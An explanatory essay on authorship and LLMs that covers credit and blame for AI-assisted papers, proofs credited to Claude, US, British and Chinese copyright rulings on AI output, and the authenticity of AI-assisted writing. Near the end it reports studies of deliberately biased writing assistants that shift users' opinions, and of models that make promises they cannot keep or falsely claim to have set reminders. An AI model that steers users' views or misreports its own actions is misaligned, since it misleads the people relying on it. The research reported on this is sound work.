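The argument is hard to resist for the case as described, but it depends on Jones having supplied the thesis. Suppose she had typed "find a publishable idea in bioethics and write the paper", then read the result carefully and approved it. She would have contributed almost nothing to the conception, much like a head of department whose general supervision doesn't earn a place on the byline. Hurshman and colleagues would probably agree, since they require the user to contribute ideas. Current models can supply the thesis as well as the draft, so there will be more papers for which no human meets the first condition, and the model can't qualify instead because it can't meet the fourth.

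The argument also shows only that Jones is an author, but the byline presents her as the sole author. Readers have usually taken a single name to mean that one person did everything. *Return of the solo author* (2026), a study of how LLMs are changing the division of labour in science, finds that publishing alone is becoming more common again, if anything most of all among the researchers least used to it. If LLMs now do work that coauthors once did, the byline no longer shows who contributed what. Junior researchers may also lose training, because they have traditionally learned to write and analyse data by doing this work for senior colleagues.

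Hurshman and colleagues notice a related unfairness. Smith's postdoc is first author and Smith is last. Jones did the same amount of work as Smith, but she is both first and last author, so her publication record looks better. They see this as a fairly strong practical reason to list the LLM as an author after all, in the position a human assistant would have had. That would correct the record, but it would also list an author nobody can hold to account. Journals could get much of the same benefit from a detailed statement of who did what, which Jones provides in the example, but people who decide on jobs and promotions tend to look at the order of the names.

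Journals can also avoid the choice by keeping their criteria and refusing the paper. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* allows AI in writing only to improve readability and language. It also prohibits papers that are primarily the result of what the tool generated. Jones let an LLM write the whole draft, so the Royal Society's journals would reject her paper even if she met every condition for authorship. Hurshman and colleagues don't object to such rules, provided nobody justifies them by saying that Jones isn't really an author.

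### Less credit, full blame

If Jones writes a brilliant paper with an LLM, she probably deserves less praise than a colleague who wrote every sentence of an equally brilliant one. But if one of her citations turns out to be made up, she can't shift any of the blame to the LLM. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023) that people who use generative AI may earn little credit for good output while remaining fully to blame for bad output.

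The asymmetry arises because credit and blame have different conditions. We give credit for skill, effort and good ideas, and using an LLM may reduce how much of each the user contributes. Carelessness can be enough for blame. A researcher who submits an excellent literature review that took ten minutes to generate has done nothing difficult, but would still be to blame if the review were full of invented studies, because it is easy to check whether a study exists.

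Journals' rules in effect treat credit and responsibility differently. The *Annals* requires authors to say which ideas came from an LLM, which reduces the credit they can claim, but also to take full responsibility for the whole paper, as they would without an LLM.

*Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (Earp et al., 2024) reports a preregistered experiment on public attitudes with 1,802 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. The participants judged people who had produced something beneficial or harmful using a standard LLM, an LLM trained further on their own earlier writing, or no AI. For beneficial output, participants generally gave more credit to users of the personalised model than to users of the standard one. For harmful output, the type of model made no significant difference to the blame, with a partial exception among the Chinese participants.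 Participants in the United Kingdom blamed people who had used an LLM of either type more than those who had used none.

This fits the idea that credit depends on how much of the user's own work went into the output, while blame mostly doesn't. The British result also suggests that some people consider using an LLM a fault in itself, which the theory doesn't require. But the experiment measured how members of the public assign credit and blame, and they may be wrong about who deserves them. The participants also weren't assessing scientific papers, where effort may matter less than whether the result is new and correct.

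The asymmetry also exists outside AI, and it isn't obviously unfair. A café owner who buys in cakes gets little credit if they are delicious and plenty of blame for serving one that has gone off. The rest of the credit goes to the baker. With an LLM, it is harder to say who gets the rest. The developer has a claim, and on Gopnik's view the people who wrote the training texts do too, but there are too many of them to credit individually.

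### A paper by Claude

Some of Anthropic's staff decided in August 2026 that the credit should go to the model. Claude is the sole named author of *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026), which is about the problem behind the Riemann hypothesis. The zeros of the zeta function are the points where its value is zero, and they determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis is that all the zeros in a certain strip lie on one line. Since 2020, the best result had been that at least five twelfths (about 42 percent) of them do. The new paper raised this to two thirds.

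According to a note on the first page, Claude produced and checked the argument, while Jarred Sumner suggested the problem and steered the search for a solution. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge, examined the result, compared it with earlier work, and "take responsibility for its communication". Anthropic adds that Claude volunteered to write up the findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Eric Easley, also on Anthropic's staff, worked with Claude on a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

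Credit and accountability, which the medical editors insist on joining, belong to different parties here. The *Annals* would not accept this byline, and it isn't obvious what a permissible one would be. If Furman and Alpöge signed the paper, its named authors would be two mathematicians who, according to the paper, studied the argument after Claude had found it. Sumner has a better claim to the conception but isn't one of those who answer for the text. Naming Claude as author more accurately shows where the proof came from.

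It also illustrates COPE's point about conflicts of interest. Anthropic sells access to Claude and benefits when people believe that Claude can do original mathematics. A human author employed by the company would have to declare that interest. Claude could write that declaration, but nobody could hold it responsible for leaving something out.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The August result came from a failed attempt to prove the whole hypothesis. Alpöge directed the attempt that succeeded in November, and he describes the division of labour in the announcement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He had been preparing for this problem since he was a student. He set the direction, which was to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish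 line".

Alpöge gives one example of what Claude contributed. Mathematicians proved a counterpart of the hypothesis long ago for function fields, a setting that resembles the whole numbers but is easier to work in. One such proof, by Sergei Stepanov, relies on multiplicity, roughly the fact that a function can be zero several times over at the same point. Nothing in the whole numbers obviously corresponds to this. Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate it with a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which would stand in for some multiplicity. Claude proposed that for a sum of length X, the chain should have √X links, so a sum with a million terms would need a thousand. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians, and says there were tens of similar moments.

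The timeline accompanying Alpöge's announcement runs from 6 October to 16 November and opens with a result announced by OpenAI, so a rival company's work is also part of the history. Alpöge has promised to thank, in a proper paper, the many people who helped him.

Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November with a short letter and about 17 million lines of Lean. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two organisations that look after Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof of the classical hypothesis the next day. No paper explained the proof. Alpöge had a document of more than 250,000 pages but thought it would be wrong to publish something so unreadable. He has acknowledged that he released the argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it, and that parts of it lie outside his expertise.

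By the medical editors' criteria, which mathematicians don't formally use, Alpöge's contribution to the conception is at least as substantial as Professor Smith's. Smith can meet the second condition by reviewing Charlie's draft, because she understands it. Alpöge has more difficulty meeting it because he relied on Lean to establish that the later parts were right. Lean checked them more reliably than any human reader could, but critical review also covers what is new in an argument, which ideas it borrows and whether there is a simpler route. Alpöge says he intends to do that review and write the proof up properly. Once he has, he will have a strong claim to be an author in the ordinary sense.

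It is harder to say how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. In August, a request to resolve the hypothesis produced only a partial result, which suggests that his guidance did matter. But he used an unreleased version of Claude in the autumn, and a better model might have needed less help. Nobody has reported giving the same model the problem without his ideas. His account is also the main evidence for who contributed what, and his employer benefits when Claude gets credit. On the other hand, his letter suggests that he did not want the credit for himself.

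Commentators' wording shows little agreement about who deserves credit. Mowshowitz named Claude before Alpöge in his title, while the mathematician Michael Rubinstein called the result the "Alpöge/Claude proof". MoveTheNeedle.news wrote that Claude "helped resolve" the puzzle. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, credited someone who had cracked the problem "by using AI", which treats Claude as a tool. A headline at AIAIAI.FYI credited the company with "Anthropic's Riemann proof".

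The answer may affect the award of the $1 million prize that the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered since 2000 for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Forshaw reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, explained in early December that the rules dated from before AI and that the institute had not decided what to do. Two days later, AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reported that a computer check alone doesn't satisfy the rules, which also require that mathematicians understand the proof and that it gain broad acceptance.

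This requirement could change who deserves credit if someone other than Alpöge turns the 17 million lines into a proof people can follow. Something similar happened after the August paper, when Youness Lamzouri, a number theorist at the University of Lorraine, confirmed Claude's result by a different, more intuitive route and then went beyond it. He told Live Science that machines dig up a treasure quickly, whereas humans dig carefully to learn how it came to be buried there. If mathematics is for human understanding, as Collas argues, then people like Lamzouri deserve much of the credit, even though they arrived second.

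### The people a proof builds on

Choosing whether to credit Alpöge or Claude still leaves out the earlier mathematicians whose ideas they used. Credit for earlier work became a public dispute in September 2026 over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. Another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up" under these equations, with a quantity such as its speed becoming infinite in finite time.

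Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had used several LLMs to prove that this can happen in three related equations when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. One of them was the Euler equation, which describes a fluid without friction. Buckmaster credited the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years constructing blow-ups with rougher forces. He and Alpöge had taken up their approach and extended it with a great deal of help from the models. Buckmaster thought Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

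Shortly before they published, OpenAI told Buckmaster that one of its internal models had proved a blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations themselves, again with an outside force. By his account, the company first said the model had simply been given the problem statement, but it then emerged that a team had been involved, had tried easier problems first, and had started after hearing about his project. Buckmaster had not seen the proof and said he was not accusing anyone. He wanted OpenAI to explain how the result came about when announcing it, including the approach that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had introduced.

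He also says that OpenAI proposed that he write the paper presenting its result and acknowledge that the model had found it. He declined. Professor Smith is an author although she wrote nothing, because the paper began with her idea and she reviewed the outcome, whereas Buckmaster would have written a whole paper about a proof he had not found. He could have become accountable for the proof by studying it, but his name would have made it harder to see where it came from.

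The race also affected the papers. Buckmaster apologised for the quality of his and Alpöge's write-ups, which he would have liked to spend weeks improving. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, observed that mathematicians working on these problems were using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up readably. Buckmaster held back one result because the computer had not finished checking it. A time-stamp shows who proved a theorem first, but it doesn't record where the ideas came from, and a proof checker can't detect whether their sources were credited.

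Mathematicians had already warned of such problems. In June, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, said that LLMs often fail to cite the human work they draw on. It also objected to companies announcing results in press releases and blog posts, because these tend to exaggerate what the tools did and undervalue the earlier work that made it possible. It asks researchers who use AI to make an active effort to find and credit their sources, and to say so when they can't.

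The declaration also holds that credit should go to humans, not automated systems. This is harder to defend than the duty to cite. Claude's August paper builds on decades of number theory, but so do papers by humans, and we credit their authors with the last step and their predecessors with the earlier work. If no human took the last step, we can decline to credit anyone with it, but crediting the predecessors with it would be inaccurate.

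The August paper at least credits its predecessors properly. It explains that Daniel Goldston and Ade Irma Suriajaya had already asked what would follow if one could remove an assumption from a 1973 proof, and had identified exactly what stood in the way. Before the paper came out, two mathematicians had studied Claude's argument and compared it with the literature. Someone has to take the time to do this, but companies racing each other to announce a proof have a reason not to wait.

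## Can copyright law recognise an author of machine-made work?

A journal can publish a proof found by an LLM without listing the LLM as an author. Authorship matters more in copyright law, because the author of a text or picture is normally its first owner and can stop others from copying it. If a work has no author, anyone may copy it. Brumfiel (2026), in *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art*, reports on a legal dispute over Tung Tung Sahur, a stick-like cartoon figure that someone made with seven prompts in an image generator. The figure became one of the best-known characters of an internet craze, and it isn't clear that anybody owns it.

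The leading American cases concern pictures. Image generators work differently from LLMs, but they raise the same problem because the user describes what they want and the model supplies the rest.

### An application in the machine's name

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a program he called the Creativity Machine, which produced a picture he titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". In May 2019 he applied to register the picture with the US Copyright Office. He named the machine as the only author and himself as the owner, and wrote that it was "Created autonomously by machine". The Office refused because no human had created the picture. Thaler twice asked it to reconsider, then sued its head, Shira Perlmutter, and lost in a federal district court in 2023. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled against him in March 2025.

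The Copyright Act of 1976 doesn't define "author". Judge Millett (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, worked out the meaning from the way Congress used the word elsewhere in the Act. She gave seven reasons for thinking that it covers only humans:

- An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, and a machine can't own property.
- Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and machines don't have lives in this sense.
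- When an author dies, certain rights go to a surviving spouse, children or grandchildren.
- An owner needs to sign a document to transfer a copyright.
- The Act protects unpublished works whatever the author's nationality or domicile, and machines have neither.
- Joint authors intend to merge their contributions, whereas machines "lack minds and do not intend anything".
- Wherever the Act mentions machines, the context suggests that they are tools with human owners.

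Millett doesn't treat any of these as a requirement by itself. People without children can be authors, and so could married women in the nineteenth century, when the law didn't let them own their copyrights. She argues that the Act as a whole makes little sense if a machine can be an author, because it would then refer to a machine's widow. She adds that the Copyright Office had adopted its human-author rule in 1973, and infers that Congress used "author" in the same sense three years later.

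Companies were a good counterexample for Thaler, because they can be authors even though, like machines, they have no widows. Millett answered that the Act allows an employer only to be "considered the author" of work done for it. In her reading, a human employee creates the work, and the law then transfers authorship to the company. Thaler couldn't use this rule by calling the Creativity Machine his employee, because there was no human authorship to transfer.

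The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which left the D.C. Circuit's decision in place, as Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* explains. This does not mean the Court agreed with the result, and appeals courts elsewhere in the country can still read the Act differently. Neither court has decided whether the Constitution requires a human author. If only the Act requires one, Congress could change the rule.

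The courts also didn't decide whether building and using the machine made Thaler himself the author, because he raised that argument too late for them to consider it. Unlike Thaler, most people who want to own AI output will name themselves as its author, so this is the question that matters for them.

### How much human input is enough?

The U.S. Copyright Office set out its answer in January 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments on AI. According to its summary, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), the test is whether a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. Any painter may use the idea of a fox crossing a frozen river at dusk, but the outline, colours and position on the ice that one painter gives the fox are expression.

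The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) applies this test to several ways of using AI. Using it as an aid, for example to remove a crowd from a film scene or to suggest an outline for a book, doesn't affect the copyright in what a person goes on to create. If someone gives the model their own drawing and it is still recognisable in the output, they keep their rights in the drawing. They can also own creative changes to the output, or a creative arrangement of several outputs. Prompts alone are not enough to make someone the author of the output, at least with the technology generally available at the time.

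The US Copyright Office drew on older disputes between people who commissioned works and people who made them. In one, a charity had asked an artist for a sculpture and given him detailed suggestions. The courts treated the suggestions as ideas and the sculptor as an author. In another, a man told a printer exactly how to rescale and combine a set of maps. The man was the author because the printer only carried out his instructions mechanically. A prompt would therefore make the user an author if the model followed it as the printer did. The Office thinks prompts leave current models much more to fill in, as the charity's suggestions did for the sculptor.

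The same reasoning applies to text. A user who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare chooses the subject and style, but not the rhymes or the words. By this standard, Professor Jones, who qualified as the author of a research paper that an LLM drafted for her, might own very little of its wording.

The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a person should count as the author if their prompts are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception. The Authors Guild replied, in effect, that models are too unpredictable for this to happen often. Both sides accept that control matters, but they differ over how much of it a prompt gives. That depends on the model and can change when a new one comes out.

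### 624 prompts

Jason Allen is testing the Office's view in court. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he made with the image generator Midjourney, won first place at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He applied for copyright that September without mentioning AI, but the picture had been in the news and the Office asked how he had made it. Allen said he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney produced four candidates each time, and he chose one, asked for variations, and eventually accepted an image. He then retouched it in Photoshop and increased its resolution.

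The Office offered to consider registering Allen's own changes if he gave up any claim to the part Midjourney had generated. He declined because he wanted copyright in the whole picture. According to the law firm McBrayer's timeline, he sued in September 2024 and asked the court in August 2025 to decide in his favour without a trial. The Office asked for the same in its own favour in January 2026. The case was still pending on 28 May 2026, when Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) appeared, and there seems to have been no ruling since.

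As Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* recounts, Allen compares Midjourney to a camera. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that a photograph of Oscar Wilde could have an author even though a machine had made the image. The photographer had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and arranged the light. Allen says he likewise chose the scene, tone and composition. He adds that luck has never ruled out copyright, since photographers often capture things they didn't plan.

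In *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office argues that Allen supplied ideas and Midjourney turned them into a picture. It points to a prompt for a "celadon owl pitcher" that produced twelve different green jugs. According to Midjourney's own instructions, a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. The Office also denies that the number of attempts helps Allen's case, because effort doesn't earn copyright, and an art collector who rejects several paintings before accepting one hasn't painted any of them.

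Variation between outputs is weaker evidence against authorship than it seems. Midjourney lets users fix a starting number, called a seed, so that repeating a prompt returns nearly the same image. This makes the image predictable but gives the user no more say over what the owl looks like. Allen's claim is weak because his prompts left so much open, and the twelve jugs are useful only because they show how much a prompt can leave open.

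He refused to disclose his prompts, comparing disclosure to explaining a magic trick, so outsiders cannot check how much he specified. His case is therefore a poor test of what Samuelson and her colleagues had in mind, a prompt detailed enough to determine what the picture looks like.

### The same picture, made three ways

The Copyright Office tested its own prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists details the model added that the prompt hadn't mentioned, including the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, clothes under the robe, and a stray human hand. Suppose three illustrators, Ana, Ben and Carla, end up with identical pictures of such a cat in front of a bookcase.

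Suppose Ana types one prompt into an image generator and keeps the first picture it produces. Under the Copyright Office's test, she holds no copyright in the picture, although she may hold copyright in the text of her prompt if it is creative enough.

Ben enters 600 prompts, rewording each one, until he gets the picture he wants. He has worked much harder than Ana and shown better judgement, but the Office would treat him the same way. Each attempt starts afresh, so he can only accept or reject whole images. The Office makes the same point about Allen, whose first 623 prompts apparently did not affect how Midjourney handled the last one.

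Suppose Carla generates an image of a cat in a robe against a blank wall, then paints out a stray hand, redraws the face and adds a bookcase herself. She can hold copyright in the face and the bookcase if they are creative enough, but probably gets no protection for removing the hand. A rival could copy the generated robe and pose without her permission, but not the bookcase. The US Copyright Office took a similar approach in 2023 to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with Midjourney images. It registered Kristina Kashtanova's text and arrangement of words and pictures, but not the images themselves.

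Newer image models make Ben's case harder to dismiss. Many of them can revise an existing picture, so he could ask for the same cat with its head turned to the left, then for a darker robe, and keep every change he liked. After several hundred such steps, much of the picture might reflect his decisions, even if the model still drew every line. The Office sets these models aside in a footnote to its brief, since Allen didn't use one. A victory for the Office would therefore leave the copyright status of pictures made this way largely undecided, though this is the most common way of working with images today.

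The example also shows how much the system relies on honesty. The three pictures look identical, so an examiner can't tell from the image who owns what, and Ana has a good reason to claim that she worked the way Carla did.

### Britain and China

Ana would have a stronger claim under British law. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives 50 years of protection to computer-generated works that have no human author, and it treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating the work as its author. Thaler could have used such a rule by naming himself as the author.

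The British rule doesn't specify whether the user or the developer makes those arrangements. In 2006 the High Court held that the author of the images shown on screen during a computer game of pool was the game's designer, not the player. Someone who types a long prompt contributes more to a picture than a player does by aiming a cue, but the developer of an image model has no particular picture in mind. British law also requires a work to be original, which courts usually take to mean that it reflects its author's own creative choices. It is unclear how a work without a human author could meet that standard. The rule's future has been in doubt since December 2024, when the government consulted on abolishing it.

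China has no special rule of this kind, but in November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court reached the result that Allen wants. A man had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and a blogger had published it without permission. The court held that the man was the author and the model was his tool, because his choice of prompts and settings, and his adjustments after seeing the first results, expressed his own aesthetic judgement. That decision doesn't bind other Chinese courts, and some have since refused protection to users who couldn't show what creative choices they had made.

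The Beijing court and the US Copyright Office agree that only a human can be an author, and both look for that person's choices in the result. But the Beijing court credited the user for guiding the process, while the Office asks which visible details the user determined. The Office therefore gives little weight to this guidance if each step produces a new picture.

### An author need not be found

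Authorship under American law depends on whether the supposed author is human and, if so, whether that person controlled the expression, so nobody had to decide whether the Creativity Machine or Midjourney is an agent. Millett's remark that machines lack minds is a position in the debate about belief and intention, but her conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if researchers established that Claude had intentions, it would still have no nationality, no heirs and no lifespan from which to calculate the term of copyright.

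Earlier cases about non-human creators also show that being an author is different from being an agent. American courts have refused to let a monkey sue over photographs it took of itself, and have held that a garden of wildflowers has no author because it owes its form to nature. The law treats the two alike, even though a monkey pressing a button is an agent on most philosophers' accounts and wildflowers don't do anything on purpose.

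The Office's view of prompts is consistent with calling the model a tool, though it may not seem so. People normally get the credit for what they do with a tool, so if Midjourney is one, the picture should be Allen's. The Office also compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, who is an agent. But the comparison only has to show that the user left most of the expression open, and something other than an agent can fill it in. Allen conceded in court that picking out a shell on the beach may not make someone its owner. The person who picks it out didn't make it, even though the sea that shaped it is neither an agent nor an author.

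Holtgrave's painter gets the credit for what the robot paints and has learned how it will respond to each command. Under the Office's test, that knowledge makes the painter an author. If the robot began to fill in most of the canvas unpredictably, the painter would stop being an author, even if the robot had not become an agent. The painting would then have no author, and anyone could reproduce it.

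## Is writing produced with a language model authentic?

Copyright doesn't depend on whether a text expresses what its author really thinks, but the person who receives a letter may care about little else. Suppose Tom's father has died, and his old friend Nora sends him a letter of condolence that she wrote with an LLM. Tom finds out and complains that the letter isn't authentic. He could mean any of these:

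- Origin: the letter doesn't come from the person who signed it.
- Expression: it doesn't express what Nora thinks and feels.
- Sincerity: nobody means it.

The philosopher Denis Dutton distinguished nominal from expressive authenticity in art. A painting has nominal authenticity if people have identified its origin correctly, and expressive authenticity if it truly expresses the values and beliefs of a person or a society. A forged Vermeer sold as a Vermeer lacks nominal authenticity, however good it looks.

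Sincerity is a separate matter. If Nora signs a printed card, she can mean the verse inside, even though it expresses nothing particular to her. If she lets a program answer her messages while she is on holiday, its reply to Tom may match her feelings exactly, but she can't have meant it because she has never seen it.

### When the software supplies the next thought

Suppose Nora is writing a letter. She types "I'll always remember your father's" and is about to mention his terrible jokes when the program suggests "kindness and generosity". He was kind and generous, so she accepts the suggestion and goes on to write about the time he lent her money, without ever mentioning his jokes.

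Barandiaran and Almendros call this midtended agency, because the software helps to form the intention as well as carry it out. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, develop the idea with a similar example. Someone at a conference says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but can't find the word for what is wrong with his writing. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker adopts the word as their own. By the paper's definition, midtension occurs when a system's contributions become part of a person's intentional making of something, while the person keeps some sense of being its author.

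Older theories of how people think with objects don't fit writing with a language model well. The best-known example, from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a museum's address in his notebook. They argue that the notebook is part of his mind. But Otto has already decided to go to the museum, and the notebook contains only what he put into it. Likewise, someone who uses a calculator has already chosen the sum. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo compare writing with generative AI to making a pot from clay that anticipates the potter's hands and starts to shape itself.

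They distinguish cases by depth, which is how finely the contributions of person and machine are interwoven. If Nora had asked for a complete letter, they would class that as conversation, much like commissioning the letter from somebody else. Midtension happens at the level of words and phrases. Tom would probably mind a fully generated letter more, even though Nora would then at least know which thoughts weren't hers.

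The cases also differ in width, which is how much information the system can use. A program that uses only the current sentence will suggest something that could be said of any dead father, whereas one with access to twenty years of Nora's letters might have suggested the jokes. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think that wider tuning can make the result more authentic, but they warn that a company with its own aims usually does the tuning. They imagine smart glasses that suggest a wine to a hesitating diner. Three wines on the list suit the meal and the diner's taste, and the glasses suggest the only one whose producer has paid for the suggestion.

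We can't tell from the definition alone whether a text is authentic. Nora might accept a phrase because it is what she was looking for, because she is tired, or because she fears her own words would be worse. All three cases count as midtension if she still feels like the author. People also influence one another in this way, as the conference example shows, and jazz musicians do so whenever they improvise together. A borrowed word isn't a problem if it helps the writer say what she was already trying to say. Experiments can test whether an assistant leads writers to say something else.

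### Writing with an opinionated assistant

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant that he had biased for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people who wrote without AI to produce a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and they were more likely to hold that opinion afterwards.

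Newer experiments, published in March 2026, tested other subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. The study's preprint, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a scale from 1 to 5. About three quarters of the people who had AI support found the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

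The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions, although they chose not to accept them and may have differed from the others in other ways. People who read the same arguments as ordinary text shifted less, which suggests that writing with the suggestions is part of the cause. Warning people about the bias, before or after the task, made no difference.

For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then interviewed them while replaying the session. Suggestions appeared when a writer stopped typing for about two seconds, often before they had finished thinking. Writers began considering whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out what they thought. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't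 wrong". The writers felt in control throughout because they could reject or change anything, but they had no control over which ideas the assistant showed them.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed records of 1,291 sessions from Jakesch's experiment. The odds that an essay covered a topic were 3.97 times as high if the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it, and 1.65 times as high when counting only the words the writer had typed without the AI. Some of this association may run the other way, because an assistant continues what is already on the page, so someone who has begun a sentence about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. But people with the positive assistant wrote about systematically different topics from people with the critical one, and the writers' own interests can hardly explain that difference. Even writers who disagreed with a suggestion could end up writing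 about its topic, as did two interviewees who disliked a suggestion so much that they wrote a rebuttal.

Researchers deliberately biased the assistants in these experiments, so the results show what such a tool can do, but not what an ordinary one usually does. The newer study also measured opinions in a survey after the task, so it doesn't show how long the change lasts. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of conversations with LLMs, reports a temporary shift in people's priorities towards more personal values. Even a small, temporary effect matters for authenticity, because the writer sends the letter while the effect lasts.

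### Whose opinion does the text express?

Ordinary AI assistants also change how writers come across. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then generated another paragraph from each writer's rating, notes or text, which the writer could edit until it reflected their opinion. Writers edited the AI version only 23 percent of the time, and preferred it to their own 63 percent of the time.

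More than 10,000 readers, who didn't know AI was involved, then rated the paragraphs. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident, and the paragraphs seem 23.4 points more informative. The writers also came across as more cheerful, less angry and better educated. These effects were weaker but persisted when the model only had to improve the writer's full paragraph.

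Röttger and colleagues call these effects distortions, which assumes that the writer's own paragraph is the right standard. It may not be, because someone with firm opinions who finds writing difficult may sound unsure on paper. When writers preferred the AI paragraph, they said just over half the time that this was because it reflected their opinion better. The writers who had sounded least confident also changed the most. For some of them, the assistant may have made the text express their views more accurately.

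Most writers said they didn't want AI to make them look more extreme, but they approved paragraphs that did. In a follow-up study, warning writers about this effect didn't change how often they edited or which version they preferred. A writer's approval is therefore weak evidence that a text accurately expresses their views, though it is better evidence that they are willing to be responsible for it.

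The exaggeration is also hard to remove. Röttger and colleagues trained a system to choose, from several AI paragraphs, the one closest to the writer's own position. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, but writers preferred the AI version in 48.8 percent of cases, down from 58.9 percent, probably because the chosen paragraphs also sounded less clear and confident. A company that wants people to use its assistant therefore has little reason to reduce exaggeration this way.

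### Is it bullshit?

If Nora reads the letter and accepts it as what she wants to tell Tom, she can mean it, just as Professor Jones could adopt the sentences in her LLM's draft. Many texts reach readers without anyone adopting them in this way. They seem to fit what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit" in a technical sense. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July speaker who goes on about the nation's founders to make the audience think of him as a patriot, not to deceive them about history.

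Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this to LLMs in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). Their main argument is roughly this:

1. Speech or text produced without concern for the truth is bullshit.
2. ChatGPT is designed to produce text that resembles human writing, and has no concern for whether that text is true.
3. Therefore, what ChatGPT produces is bullshit, even when it happens to be true.

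"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, which is text produced without concern for whether it is true. Hard bullshit also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, so whether ChatGPT produces it depends on whether it has intentions. The paper also argues against calling a model's errors "hallucinations", because the word suggests that the model normally perceives the world and has misperceived it this time. Barandiaran and Almendros think the argument is better than the paper's title suggests, but they worry that dismissive descriptions of LLMs distract people from what the systems can do, including the harm they can cause.

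The second premise describes the first stage of training better than the last stage, which often rewards correct answers. Hicks and colleagues could reply that rewarding a system for true answers doesn't make it care about truth. That is fair, but a pocket calculator doesn't care about truth either, and nobody calls its answers bullshit. So the first premise is too broad, unless it applies only to things that can care. In that case, anyone who uses it against ChatGPT has to grant the model more of a mind than most sceptics would like.

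One could defend the argument by saying that the calculator's designers cared whether its answers were true. But then the charge is against the people who build and sell LLMs, and its strength depends on how reliable their product is in a given subject. The charge can also apply to users. If Nora sends Tom a generated letter without checking whether his father really "lit up every room", she fits Frankfurt's description whether or not the model does.

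### Promises that nothing can keep

A promise has to be possible to keep as well as sincere. Suppose Nora asks a chatbot to remind her to ring Tom on the anniversary of the funeral, and it replies, "Of course, I'll remind you." If the chatbot has no scheduler and runs only when she writes to it, it can't send the reminder. Because Nora is relying on it, she doesn't write the date down and doesn't ring Tom.

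Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call a promise of later action an empty commitment if the system can't carry it out. A broken promise comes to light only later, but one can identify an empty promise immediately by checking what the system can do. Tang and colleagues tested several models, with different software tools, on 293 requests for later action, such as reminders. Four small models that anyone can download failed in 45.9 percent of their replies when they had no tools and no information about their own limits. They made an empty promise in 37.2 percent of replies and falsely reported having done something, such as setting a reminder, in 8.7 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol, a leading commercial model, failed in only 4.4 percent.

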